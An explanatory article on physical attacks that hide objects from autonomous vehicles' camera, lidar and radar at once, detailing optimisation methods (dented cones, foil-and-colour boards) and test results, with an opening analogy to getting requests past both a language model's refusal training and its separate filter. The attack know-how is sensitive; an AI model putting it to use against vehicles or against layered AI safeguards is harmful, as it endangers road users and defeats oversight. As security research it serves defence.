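# Physical attacks that fool a vehicle's camera and lidar together, and what they show about layered safeguards

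## How camera and lidar are combined, and what the combination is meant to guarantee

Sensor fusion is the step in an automated vehicle's software that combines data from several sensors into one description of the road. Most developers of such vehicles fit cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and many add radar. They do so for accuracy and because they expect one sensor to catch what another misses. Since 2021, security researchers have built objects, and simulated false signals, that fool several sensors about the same thing at once. Such a joint attack leaves the fusion step with no correct source to rely on. The same problem may also apply to language models, which developers protect with both trained refusal and a separate filter, hoping that a request that gets past one will not get past the other.

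Waymo (2024) gave its sixth-generation robotaxi 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, and said it used three kinds of sensor for redundancy. When it announced driverless operation with that generation of hardware, Waymo (2026) described lidar and radar as the backup for conditions that limit a camera's view. Tesla's robotaxi, by contrast, has only one kind of sensor for an attacker to fool. Fortune (2025) reported that it uses only cameras, in line with Elon Musk's long-held view that other sensors are expensive and unnecessary.

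### What the sensors measure, and what a detector makes of it

A camera measures the light that arrives from each direction. A single image shows an object's colour and the angle at which it lies, but not its distance, so the same orange patch could come from a small cone nearby or a larger one farther off. Lidar measures distance by sending out pulses of infrared light and timing their return, which locates each reflecting point in three dimensions. The points from one scan form a point cloud, which is sparse and holds little information about colour or markings. According to Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, the two sensors are usually paired because lidar provides depth and the camera provides texture.

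Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, speed and, more coarsely, direction. It keeps working in fog and rain but resolves less detail than a camera or lidar, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. An object appears in radar data as a peak of returned energy at some distance. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the software discards peaks below a threshold, which it estimates from the background noise. The software misses real objects if the threshold is too high and detects many that aren't there if it is too low.

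A main argument for combining sensors is that they fail in different ways. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of fog, heavy rain and snow, which interfere with both camera and lidar. In these conditions the camera might miss a real object, while the lidar might detect one that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its light.

To recognise objects from these measurements, the vehicle needs a detector, a neural network that turns sensor data into boxes around objects. From an image, it produces flat rectangles, each with a label such as "cone" and a confidence score. With lidar, the software usually first sorts the points into the cells of a grid and summarises each cell, for instance by the number of points in it or their average height. The network uses those summaries to produce three-dimensional boxes, also with scores. The software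 then deletes every box whose score falls below a threshold, so an attacker can hide a cone by lowering its score below that threshold, without making the cone invisible to the sensors.

### One traffic cone, three kinds of fusion

Zhu and colleagues sort fusion systems for object detection into decision-level, feature-level and cascaded designs. Suppose a traffic cone stands in the lane ahead of a car with one camera and one lidar.

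In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and fusion starts after both detectors have finished. The image detector produces a rectangle labelled "cone", and the lidar detector produces a box some metres ahead. The fusion step projects the lidar box into the image and measures its overlap with the rectangle. If the overlap is large enough, the step treats the two as one object and can take the object's type from the camera and its distance from the lidar. If only one detector has found the cone, a rule must decide whether to accept the detection, and engineers often write that rule by hand. Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, the two open-source driving systems that Cao and colleagues attacked, both work this way. Cao and colleagues suggest that industry likes this design because engineers can swap detectors, trace errors and add safety rules.

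A hand-written rule for combining sensors can fail without an attack. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) traces one simulated crash to such a rule in Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that combines camera and radar. Under the rule, the software ignored any vehicle ahead if the camera's confidence was below 50%. The camera model's confidence in the car ahead was 49.9%, so although the radar measured the car's position correctly, the software didn't use that reading and the vehicle hit the car. Using the radar reading would have avoided the collision.

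In feature-level fusion, one network turns the camera image into features, which are arrays of numbers that encode things like edges and colours at each place. Another network does the same for the lidar point cloud. A third network merges the two sets and produces the boxes, so the system detects the cone only at this last step, from the merged features, and gives it a single score. A few lidar points and a blurred orange patch may together be enough for a detection, even when each is too weak for its own detector. The drawbacks are that an engineer can no longer look up which sensor found the cone, and that training rather than a written rule determines how much each sensor counts.

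Cascaded fusion uses the sensors one after the other. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) describes one such network, Frustum PointNet, which first detects objects in the image and marks each with a rectangle. It then extends each rectangle outward into a frustum, a pyramid without its tip, which contains every place where the object could stand. The lidar part of the network searches only the points inside that frustum. This is efficient for the cone, because the rectangle picks out a narrow wedge of the scene and the lidar points supply the distance. But if the image detector misses the cone, the lidar part never examines the cone's points, however clearly they outline it.

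Papers label fusion methods inconsistently. Many surveys, including *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), distinguish early, mid-level and late fusion, depending on how much each sensor's data are processed before being combined. But *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* lists Frustum PointNet under early fusion, *DecoratingFusion* (2025) lists it under late fusion, and *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) classes it as cascaded. The terms decision-level, feature-level and cascaded are more useful here because the order of events is what matters for security.

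Researchers have been moving away from decision-level (late) fusion. *DecoratingFusion* describes late fusion as simple and able to keep working when only one sensor does, but notes that it combines the least detail and often performs poorly. Most of the recent camera-radar models also merge features midway, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

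Merging camera and lidar data early makes it harder for either sensor to serve as a backup for the other. In *True Redundancy*, the driving-technology company Mobileye distinguishes complementary sensors, which each sense certain elements of a scene, from redundant sensors, which each sense all of them. Mobileye builds one channel from cameras and another from radar and lidar, and each has to produce a full model of the surroundings on its own. By that standard, the cascaded design above has no real backup for detecting the cone, because its lidar part cannot find anything that the camera has not already found.

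### A truth table for two rules

Decision-level fusion makes it easiest to see what combining sensors can guarantee, because one can write down the whole rule. If each sensor's detector outputs yes or no, an "either" rule reports an object when at least one sensor detects it, and a "both" rule reports it only when both do.

| Camera detects a cone | Lidar detects a cone | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
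|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cone | Cone |
| Yes | No | Cone | No cone |
| No | Yes | Cone | No cone |
| No | No | No cone | No cone |

Attackers may try to cause either of two errors. In a hiding attack, the vehicle fails to detect a real object and may hit it. In a phantom attack, the vehicle detects an object that is not there and may brake hard or swerve.

When a real cone is in the lane and no one has tampered with the sensors, both the camera and the lidar detect it. Under an "either" rule, the car registers an object if at least one sensor detects it, so an attacker must fool both sensors to hide the cone. Under a "both" rule, the two sensors must detect the object, so fooling one is enough to hide it. If there is no cone and the attacker wants the car to register one, fooling one sensor is enough under the "either" rule, while the "both" rule requires fooling two.

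No other rule for combining two yes-or-no answers avoids this problem. The sensors disagree only in the middle rows, and any rule must give an answer in each. Answering "cone" in both rows is the "either" rule, and answering "no cone" in both is the "both" rule. The only other option is to always follow the same sensor. If that sensor is the camera, the lidar no longer matters, and an attacker who fools the camera can hide a cone or create one.

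Suppose a vehicle has *n* sensors and reports an object when at least *k* of them detect it. An attacker must fool *k* sensors to create a phantom object, and *n* − *k* + 1 to hide a real one, so that fewer than *k* still detect it. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1. With two sensors the sum is 3, so one of the attacks requires fooling only one sensor. With a third sensor and a majority vote, each attack requires fooling two.

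Developers like such votes for a practical reason. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* puts the driving needed to check a sensing system directly at more than a billion hours, which it equates to a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. If separate subsystems vote, engineers can test each one to a much lower standard and multiply. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, work through an example while describing the safety case for a BMW system that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. Their imagined car brakes if at least two of its camera, lidar and radar detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The estimated failure rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, since a sensor with no recorded misses is still not perfect. The vote fails when two or three sensors fail together:

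*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

That is about one encounter in 90,000. The developers would need roughly 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing the complete system. The figures are illustrative, and the multiplication is valid only if one sensor's failure does not change the chance that another fails. Werling and colleagues assume this in a first analysis because the sensors are of different kinds.

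### The assumption that one source stays correct

The BMW example is about accidents. Cao and colleagues describe the corresponding belief about attacks, which is that if an attacker does not or cannot attack every source at once, some fusion algorithm could always use an unattacked source to detect or prevent the attack. They report that security researchers widely accepted this and therefore recommended fusion as a general defence.

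Combining camera and lidar can give some protection against lidar spoofing, in which an attacker sends the lidar a false signal that it records as a real measurement. When Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points without regard to what the camera recorded, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms, because the two sensors' data did not match.

But the assumption means only that a suitable rule exists. The car may not be running that rule, and people may be unable to know in advance which sensor the attacker will leave alone. Openpilot, for example, had a correct radar reading but no rule that used it. In the truth table, the "either" rule is the right one against hiding and the "both" rule is the right one against phantoms, and a car has to be ready for both kinds of attack. A real system can break some ties with other information, such as confidence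 scores or recent detections, but it still needs a way to tell which sensor is wrong. Khan and colleagues point out that this makes the fusion logic itself a target. They also found that most of the 48 studies they reviewed targeted a single sensor.

The discussion so far covers attacks that leave one source reliable. If both detectors miss the cone, the car is in the bottom row, where the two rules give the same result, so preferring one sensor over the other can't help. Cao and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only when both detectors failed. No rule for combining the two sets of detections could correct such a failure, though a vehicle with a particular rule might be easier to fool than their figures suggest.

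### How attackers make a detector wrong

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give the wrong output, but that still closely resembles an ordinary input. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classes the use of such inputs against a trained model as evasion, which is distinct from tampering with the training data. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. To find an adversarial example, an attacker usually keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the input instead. The attacker calculates how each small change to the input would affect the confidence score, then changes the input in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions the score falls below the threshold, often with little visible change to the input.

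A physical attack is harder than editing an image file because the attacker can only change what stands in front of the sensor. A pattern that works in one photograph may fail a few metres farther back, at another angle or in different light, and a car approaching a cone records it repeatedly. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern for average success over many positions.

How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can calculate directly how its output responds to the input. An attacker who knows little or nothing about the model is limited to a black-box attack. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as a test of the worst case, with many levels of partial knowledge in between. Cao and colleagues chose the white-box setting, arguing that it is realistic enough because an attacker could buy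 or rent a vehicle and reverse-engineer its software, or pick a target that runs open-source code. Hallyburton and colleagues assumed an attacker who could neither access the car's processing nor attack the camera.

Before 2021, each type of physical attack on vehicle perception was suited to one sensor. Stickers, posters and paint change an object's colours but not its shape, so laser pulses still return from the same places after the same delays, and the point cloud hardly changes. A sticker may still have some effect, because lidar also records how strongly each pulse returns and some detectors use that information. Lasers aimed at a lidar could plant false points in the cloud. Laser light can also disturb a camera, but according to Cao and colleagues nobody had studied whether it would fool a camera's detector. An attacker could in principle use stickers against the camera and a laser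 against the lidar, but this costs more, is easier to notice and requires precise timing between the two. Cao and colleagues instead used the object's shape, which both sensors record.

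## One shape that hides an object from both camera and lidar

Cao and colleagues call their attack MSF-ADV, where MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion. It is a hiding attack that uses a single misshapen object, such as a traffic cone that looks slightly worn. A dent in the cone's side changes where laser pulses land and how long they take to return, which moves the cone's points in the point cloud. The dent also changes the cone's outline and shading in the camera image. If the attacker can find a shape that lowers both detectors' confidence far enough, the object fools both, and the attacker doesn't need to aim or synchronise anything.

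The attack changes the cone's shape but not its colour. Painted patterns might also fool the camera, but they would make the cone look odd and are hard to print accurately. A dented cone doesn't look out of place, because real cones are often battered. Cao and colleagues add on their project page that changing the colour could have improved the attack only slightly, since shape alone succeeded in over 90% of their digital tests.

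Someone who wants to cause a crash could do so more simply by throwing rocks onto the road. The paper argues that rocks endanger human drivers too, whereas a cone that people can see but the software misses reveals a flaw specific to automated driving.

### What the attacker minimises

The search for a shape starts from a digital model of an ordinary cone. The model is a mesh, a set of points called vertices joined into small flat triangles. The software moves the vertices and leaves the connections between them unchanged. For a system with separate camera and lidar detectors, it looks for the altered shape *S*′ that minimises

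E*ₜ*[*c*(*t*(*S*′)) + *l*(*t*(*S*′))] + *λ* · *R*(*S*′, *S*)

while no vertex moves more than a distance *ε* along any axis. Here *S* is the ordinary cone, and *c* and *l* are the confidence scores that the camera and lidar detectors give the altered one. E*ₜ* is the average over random shifts and rotations *t*, which stand for the approaching car's changing view. *R* is a penalty for rough surfaces, and *λ* sets how much that penalty counts.

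The attack targets both detectors together by adding their scores. A very low camera score could offset a high lidar score, so a low sum doesn't guarantee that both detectors miss the cone. The search therefore continues until neither detector reports it. The formula can leave out the hand-written fusion rules, which have no gradient to follow, because they don't matter once both detectors miss the cone.

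The roughness penalty is zero when neighbouring vertices move together and large when one moves outward and the other inward. A smaller part of the penalty keeps the cone from extending below the road surface. Cao and colleagues also ran the search without the smoothness part. The attack succeeded every time either way, but 89% of the mesh's triangles cut through other triangles without the smoothness part, compared with 14% with it. Smoothness therefore made the cone much easier to print.

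The main tests used a cone one metre tall and set the cap *ε* to 2 cm. The search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves every vertex a small step in the direction that lowers the total, then pulls any vertex that has passed the cap back to it.

The attacker needs white-box knowledge of both detectors to calculate the direction of each step. *Security of Multi-Sensor Fusion based Perception in AD under Physical-World Attacks*, a short demonstration paper by Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022), also assumes that the attacker can place an object on the road and record sensor data there beforehand.

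### Why both sensors have to be simulated

Printing a new cone and driving past it at each of a thousand steps would be impractical, so software has to simulate what the camera and lidar would record. The software must also calculate how each pixel and lidar point would change if a vertex moved slightly, which ordinary simulations don't do. A simulation that does this is called differentiable.

The reason is the chain rule from calculus. On the lidar side, the effect of a vertex position *v* on the confidence score *l* is a product of three effects:

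∂*l*/∂*v* = ∂*l*/∂*F* · ∂*F*/∂*P* · ∂*P*/∂*v*

Moving the vertex moves the lidar points *P*, which changes the summary features *F* that the network receives, and so changes the score. The search's gradient is the product of the rates of change at these three steps. If any of the three rates is zero, the gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to move the vertex.

To compute the last factor, ∂*P*/∂*v*, the software casts rays from the lidar's position and records where each ray first meets the mesh. Tilting a triangle slightly changes the ray's length slightly, so the gradient is easy to compute. For the camera, a differentiable renderer draws the cone into a photograph of the road.

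Both simulations use the same mesh, and the measured offset between the car's camera and lidar determines how each sensor views it. This keeps the attack physically possible, because if the attacker altered the image and the point cloud separately, the search might find two changes that no single object could produce.

### How sorting points into cells blocks the gradient

The middle factor, ∂*F*/∂*P*, was harder, because Apollo's network receives summaries of grid cells instead of the points themselves. If one of five points in a cell moves a millimetre, the cell's point count stays at five unless the point crosses the border, in which case it drops abruptly to four. The gradient of the count is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the border, so the search cannot use it to find which way to move the point.

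Several of the same researchers had met this problem in an earlier attack on Apollo's lidar detector alone. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a point is in a cell with a fraction. Their first version used trilinear interpolation, which shares each point among the eight nearest cells according to its distance from their centres. For cells one unit wide, a cell's share is

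(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)(1 − *d*₃)

where *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ are the distances from the point to the cell's centre along the three axes.

In their example for MSF-ADV, Cao and colleagues place a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1). It lies in the cell centred at (1, 1, 0), so the three distances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The true cell receives

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

of the point, and the seven neighbouring cells share the remaining 0.496. The largest of those shares, 0.216, goes to the cell centred at (1, 0, 0). The fractions now change smoothly as the point moves, so the search has a gradient. But the simulated network receives only half a point in a cell where the real software would count a whole one. A shape that fools the simulation may then fail against the real system, and in the 2019 paper Cao and colleagues reported this difficulty when they carried objects over to Apollo's actual preprocessing.

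The remedy was to replace each distance *d* with

½ + ½ tanh(*μ*(*d* − ½))

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and *μ* sets how steep it is. The new expression is close to 0 when the point is less than half a cell from the centre, and close to 1 when it is farther away. In the example, all three distances are below one half, so each bracket is almost exactly 1 and the true cell receives 1.0 of the point, as it would in the real software. The curve is still smooth, so a gradient exists near the cell borders.

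The software can also calculate the other features from these shares. For example, the count is the sum of the shares in a cell, and the mean height is an average weighted by those shares.

Points blur across cells again if the steepness *μ* is too low, while too high a value makes the curve nearly as abrupt as the original border, so the gradient disappears almost everywhere. In a test on 20 scenes, the attack succeeded in 100% of them at the chosen steepness, 75% at a tenth of that value, and 60% at ten times it.

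### Digital tests on recorded scenes

Cao and colleagues first inserted their objects digitally into scenes from KITTI, a public collection of camera images and lidar scans from real roads. The objects were a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in. For each type, they chose 100 scenes in which the system always detected the ordinary version. They placed the object 7 m ahead of the car, roughly the braking distance at 25 mph. They treat this as the shortest distance at which detection could still prevent a crash in normal driving.

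They paired two lidar detectors, from older and newer versions of Apollo, with two camera detectors, one from Apollo and the other YOLO v3, a widely used image detector that Autoware.AI includes. The blank cells in the table are combinations they did not test, because the detectors do not all support the same object types. A trial counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object.

| Lidar detector | Camera detector | Traffic cone | Bench | Toy car |
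|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLO v3 | | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLO v3 | | 100% | 97% |

The toy car was the hardest of the three objects to hide, perhaps because the detectors had seen so many cars in training. All three objects are small. The researchers avoided full-size cars because they are hard to print, and they say on the project page that the attack partly exploits detectors' general difficulty with small objects. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would hide a lorry. At least 66% of attacks still succeeded against the defences the researchers tried on the same detectors.

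The search ran separately for each scene, with that scene's image and point cloud as the background. The 100% success rate therefore means that an attacker who knows the detectors and has recorded the road could find a suitable cone for each of the 100 scenes, but not necessarily one cone that works in all of them.

A tighter cap made the attack less reliable. Against the newest Apollo detectors, the cone succeeded in 100% of scenes with the 2 cm cap, 93% with a 1 cm cap and 76% with a 0.5 cm cap.

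To test whether people would notice the altered cone, Cao and colleagues showed images to 105 people with driving experience. About 60% accepted the altered cone as a valid traffic cone, about the same share as accepted the ordinary one. Fewer accepted either of two cones with ordinary breakage. When participants had to pick the most abnormal shape, they chose the altered cone least often. This is weak evidence about a real road because about 40% rejected even the ordinary cone, which the researchers suspect happened because the digitally inserted objects looked unrealistic.

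They also varied the cone's position over braking distances for speeds of about 20 to 55 mph. Cones from a search at a single position stayed hidden about 80% of the time. When the search averaged over many positions and angles, as in the formula above, the figure rose to about 96%. Both figures come from separate images, so they don't show whether the few detections would come early enough for a car to stop.

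An attacker without access to the target's detectors could design the object to fool other detectors and hope it also fools the target's. For the toy car, such transfers among the four detector pairs succeeded about 75% of the time on average. That average probably overstates how well the attack would work against an unfamiliar system, because in eight of the twelve possible transfers only one of the two detectors changes, so the object still faces one it was designed to fool. Cao and colleagues caution on the project page that two driving systems may be too few to support a general conclusion.

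### Random dents compared with optimised ones

Cao and colleagues tested whether any cone with a few centimetres of damage would confuse the detectors, whatever the pattern. They moved the vertices by random amounts and tried the resulting cones against the newest Apollo detectors in the same 100 scenes. Both detectors missed the random cones in 8% of scenes and the optimised cones in all of them.

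The amount of movement doesn't explain the difference, since the random cones were, if anything, more distorted than the optimised ones. Vertices moved 3.35 cm on average in the random cones and 3.28 cm in the optimised ones. The largest movements along one axis were about 10 cm in the random cones, but were capped at 2 cm in the optimised ones.

A vertex that moves the full 2 cm along all three axes moves 2 × √3 ≈ 3.46 cm in total. An average displacement of 3.28 cm means that the search pushed most of the original cone's vertices close to the limit in all three directions. The attack therefore relies on a coordinated pattern of small movements over the whole surface, and the direction of each movement matters.

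Random noise moves each vertex separately, whereas a real dent moves a whole patch of surface together, so the 8% figure doesn't estimate how often battered cones go undetected. Apollo detected both of the broken cones in the user study. The gap between 8% and 100% still matters for any safety argument that relies on how rarely two sensors fail together by chance.

The researchers also tried a genetic algorithm, which creates many candidate shapes, keeps those with the lowest detection scores and varies them to make the next batch. It had the same objective and 2 cm cap as the gradient search but used no gradients. It succeeded in 9% of scenes after trying 2,000 candidates per scene, twice as many as the gradient search used. The gradient search lowered the objective by the same amount in only 133 steps.

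This also gives a rough idea of what a black-box attacker could do if they had their own car and could run its detectors repeatedly. The genetic algorithm ran for about four hours, and Cao and colleagues note that more time could raise its success rate.

A search without gradients had done much better against lidar alone. In the 2019 paper, Cao and colleagues hid a 50 cm object in 28 of 45 trials (62%) with an evolutionary search, compared with 32 (71%) with gradients. The search without gradients may do so much worse against camera and lidar together because it has to fool two detectors. We can't tell from this comparison, because the earlier test also used a different object and an older version of Apollo, and it penalised large movements without setting a fixed cap.

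### What happened with printed objects

The digital tests rely on the simulated sensors matching real ones. Cao and colleagues checked this in two physical experiments, neither of which tested both sensors at full scale.

The full-size experiment used a lidar-equipped car and a 75 cm cube altered until it looked like an odd rock. As the car drove around a plain box of the same size, Apollo's older lidar detector found the box in 84 of 99 frames. It found the altered cube in only 1 of 108. In the 2019 paper, the lidar detector similarly missed an earlier printed object in all 36 frames but found a plain box in 12 of 18.

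These results show that a printed shape can go undetected by a real lidar detector. They are less extensive than the frame counts suggest, because successive frames from one drive past one object are closely related. The cube experiment also provides no evidence about fusion. The project page lists a camera detector for this test and describes the cube as hidden from both sensors, but the paper reports only lidar results. According to the paper, the team lost access to the car before it could do more. The 2022 demonstration showed the same cube and added no full-size test of both sensors.

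To test both sensors together, the team built a miniature road in the laboratory and printed a cone at a scale of 1:6.67. They photographed it with a phone, scanned it with a small lidar and enlarged the point cloud to full size in software. The newest Apollo detectors found an ordinary miniature cone at 19 of 20 randomly chosen positions, but both missed the altered cone at 18 of the same 20.

The team then ran the altered cone's data through the same camera detector and the older lidar detector, which they hadn't designed the cone to fool. Both detectors missed the altered cone at 17 of 20 positions. In this test, the system found even the ordinary cone at only 16 positions, and the altered cone stayed hidden at 14 of those.

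The miniature experiment is the only physical evidence in the paper that one shape can hide an object from both detectors at once. Its main weakness is that the sensors were too close to the cone. At full scale, they would have been 3 to 3.5 m away, at most half the 7 m that the paper gives as the shortest useful detection distance, so the test doesn't show that a printed cone would stay hidden while a car still had room to stop. The test also used a printed paper road in a laboratory, which left out sunlight, weather and the vibration of a moving car.

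### Collisions in simulation

A missed detection matters only if the car then hits the object. Because a crash test with a real automated vehicle would have been expensive and dangerous, Cao and colleagues connected Apollo to the LGSVL driving simulator. The simulator supplied camera and lidar data from a single-lane road, where Apollo drove towards a cone at 30 km/h.

Apollo stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100. Both detectors missed the altered cone in every logged frame, so the failure occurred before the fusion step. The team had made this cone for the earlier digital tests, so it worked against a background they hadn't designed it for. This partly answers the concern that an attacker would have to optimise a new cone for each scene.

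The 100 runs varied only slightly, because of randomness in the simulator and delays in its messages. They show only that the result is repeatable for one cone, one road and one speed. The sensor data were also synthetic.

It remains unclear how many commercial systems share the weakness. By 18 May 2021, Cao and colleagues had notified 31 companies developing or testing automated vehicles. Nineteen had replied, most of which were still investigating whether the attack affected them.

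### Shape attacks on learned fusion

Cao and colleagues did not test feature-level fusion in their original experiments and left it for later work. In principle, the attacker would only need to minimise the combined network's single confidence score instead of the sum of two.

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) have since tested the attack digitally with their own version of MSF-ADV. They inserted a traffic cone into recorded scenes and counted a success when the cone's confidence score fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. The attack succeeded in 73% of cases against DeepInteraction and 3% against BEVFusion, although both detectors use feature-level fusion.

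BEVFusion is more vulnerable to changes of shape than MSF-ADV's 3% success rate suggests. Cui and colleagues used MSF-ADV as a baseline for their own method, and they required one shape per detector to work across many scenes, which is harder than finding a new shape for each scene. Their method succeeded in 60% of cases against BEVFusion by changing only the shape. When it also changed the cone's colours, it succeeded in 81% of cases against BEVFusion and 100% against DeepInteraction. They haven't yet made one of these cones or tested it with real sensors.

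## Adding radar: one object with a different material for each sensor

A misshapen object can mislead a camera and a lidar, but it does little to hide a car from radar. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier attack that puts a 3D-printed object on a car's roof. In 100 recorded scenes, the camera detector missed the car 99% of the time and the lidar detector about half the time. The radar detected the car in every scene, because the object did not weaken the echo from the rest of the car.

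Zhu and colleagues therefore added a colour patch and a metal foil to a piece of cardboard, so that different layers act on different sensors. In MSF-ADV, a single shape has to mislead both detectors, so any change to it affects both the camera and the lidar. With the layered board, the attacker can adjust the colours for the camera without changing what the lidar or radar records. An attacker places the boards near a real car so that an automated vehicle coming up behind fails to detect that car, whereas the cone was altered so that the cone itself would go undetected.

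Running three existing attacks at once would be much harder because the attacker would need stickers for the camera, several hovering drones for the lidar, and a transmitter that sends false signals to the radar. According to Zhu and colleagues, such transmitters need either timing accurate to less than a nanosecond or a fixed distance and angle to the radar. In earlier experiments, researchers connected the transmitter to the radar by cable or kept both stationary. A board that only reflects light and radio waves needs no timing.

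### How the board affects each sensor

The colour patch changes some of the pixels in the camera image. As in other camera attacks, the attacker searches for colours that lower the detector's confidence that a car is present. The patch has no effect on the lidar points or the radar echo.

The board's surface reflects laser pulses, which adds a cluster of points to the point cloud, and blocks pulses that would have reached the car, which removes some of the car's points. Lidar detectors learn mostly from where points lie, so the board's position matters more to them than its size or tilt. Zhu and colleagues measured this by varying one property at a time and recording the gap between each detector's highest and lowest confidence. When they changed the position, the average gap was 0.81 for lidar, 0.94 for the camera and 0.93 for radar. When they changed the tilt, the gap was 0.65 for radar,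 0.15 for lidar and 0.12 for the camera.

Tilt matters for radar because smooth metal reflects radar waves almost as a mirror reflects light (specular reflection) and lets very little of the energy through. A car has surfaces at many angles, so some of them reflect energy back to the radar. A flat metal sheet in front of part of the car blocks the waves headed for that part and reflects most of them in one direction. If the sheet is tilted so that it reflects them away from the radar, the car's echo becomes weaker.

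Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *TileMask*, an earlier attack on radar alone, modelled the amplitude of the echo from a small metal tile as

*A*ᵣ = *εA*ᵢ exp(−*θ*²/2*σ*²)

Here *A*ᵢ is the amplitude of the transmitted signal, and *θ* is the angle between the strongest reflection and the direction back to the radar. The constant *σ* describes how widely the metal scatters the waves, and *ε* depends on the material and the tile's area. The echo has 61% of its maximum amplitude when *θ* equals *σ*, 14% at 2*σ*, and about 1% at 3*σ*. Smoother metal has a smaller *σ*, so it takes less tilt to lose the echo.

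### Why the radar misses a car that still returns an echo

The foil doesn't have to cover the whole car. Some parts of a car return far more energy than others, and the radar software misses the car once the peak of the car's return falls below the detection threshold.

Radar software often sets that threshold with a method called constant false alarm rate (CFAR), which adjusts the threshold to the background noise so that noise alone crosses it only at a chosen, very low rate.

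A simple textbook model shows why engineers can't just lower the threshold to catch weaker echoes. If the noise power at each position varies randomly around a mean *μ* and follows an exponential distribution, the chance that it exceeds a threshold *T* is e^(−*T*/*μ*). To keep that chance at *p*, the software needs

*T* = *μ* ln(1/*p*)

For a false alarm probability of one in a million, the threshold is about 13.8 times the mean noise. Halving the threshold raises the probability to one in a thousand. A radar that checked 100,000 positions a second would go from one false alarm every ten seconds to 100 every second.

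Trees, buildings and lamp posts on real roads also return echoes. Zhu and colleagues argue that a lower threshold would make the vehicle brake often or not move at all. Choosing a threshold is like choosing between the "either" and "both" rules for fusion, because a setting that makes hiding attacks harder also makes phantom objects more common.

### The trade-off between effect and size

More and larger boards would hide a car more reliably, but they would cost more and be easier to notice. Zhu and colleagues express this trade-off as a search for the boards that minimise

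*M* + *αN* + *βL*

where *M* is the fusion system's confidence in the target car, *N* is the number of boards and *L* is their total area. The weights *α* and *β* set how much the attacker cares about using few and small boards.

For decision-level fusion, they replace *M* with the sum of the three detectors' confidence scores, for the same reason as in MSF-ADV. A conventional radar detector has no confidence score, so they construct one from the height of the car's peak, *f*, and the threshold, *f*ₜ:

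1 / (1 + exp(*f*ₜ − *f*))

This equals 0.5 when the peak is exactly at the threshold and approaches zero as the peak falls below it.

Gradients alone can't solve the problem, because the number of boards is a whole number and can't change in small steps, and because the lidar software again sorts points into cells, which blocks the gradient. Cao and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the sorting, while Zhu and colleagues avoided it by splitting the search in two.

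They first use an evolutionary search to find positions for the boards that lower the lidar detector's confidence, favouring positions where changing a board's colour or tilt is also likely to affect the camera and radar. The lidar score depends almost entirely on position, so once the positions are fixed, the software can leave that score out and use gradients to adjust colour and tilt. Between rounds of adjustment, it removes boards or parts of boards that contribute little.

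Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 100 scenes from KITTI, with radar signals they simulated from the lidar data. They counted a success only when all three detectors missed the car. The full method succeeded in 94% of cases, using an average of 2.4 boards. When they chose the positions at random and optimised everything else, it succeeded in 1%. As with the randomly dented cones, an arbitrary object rarely fools all the sensors.

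They also tried a genetic algorithm that adjusted every property at once, and it succeeded in 34% of cases. Taken separately, the lidar detector missed the car in 67% of cases, the camera detector in 79% and the radar in 65%. Multiplying these gives

0.67 × 0.79 × 0.65 ≈ 0.34

which matches the measured rate of joint failure. With these boards in place, then, the detectors seem to have failed roughly independently of one another. They failed together often because the boards made each of them likely to fail. One set of 100 scenes can't establish this as a general pattern, but it suggests that a joint attack doesn't need to link the sensors' errors in any special way.

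### Tests with a real car

For the physical tests, Zhu and colleagues fitted a Lincoln sedan with a camera, a lidar and a radar, and drove it towards a Honda sedan from 30 m away to 5 m away. They did this in two scenes, with two drones each holding one board. The camera detector was YOLO v3, and the radar used a conventional threshold. The lidar detector was PointPillars, a network that open-source driving systems use. In a further test, they fixed the boards to the target car and disguised them as advertising.

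| Test | Frames | Camera detects car | Lidar detects car | Radar detects car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone test, no boards | 343 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Drone test, with boards | 351 | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| Advertising test, no boards | 161 | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Advertising test, with boards | 138 | 1% | 6% | 0% |

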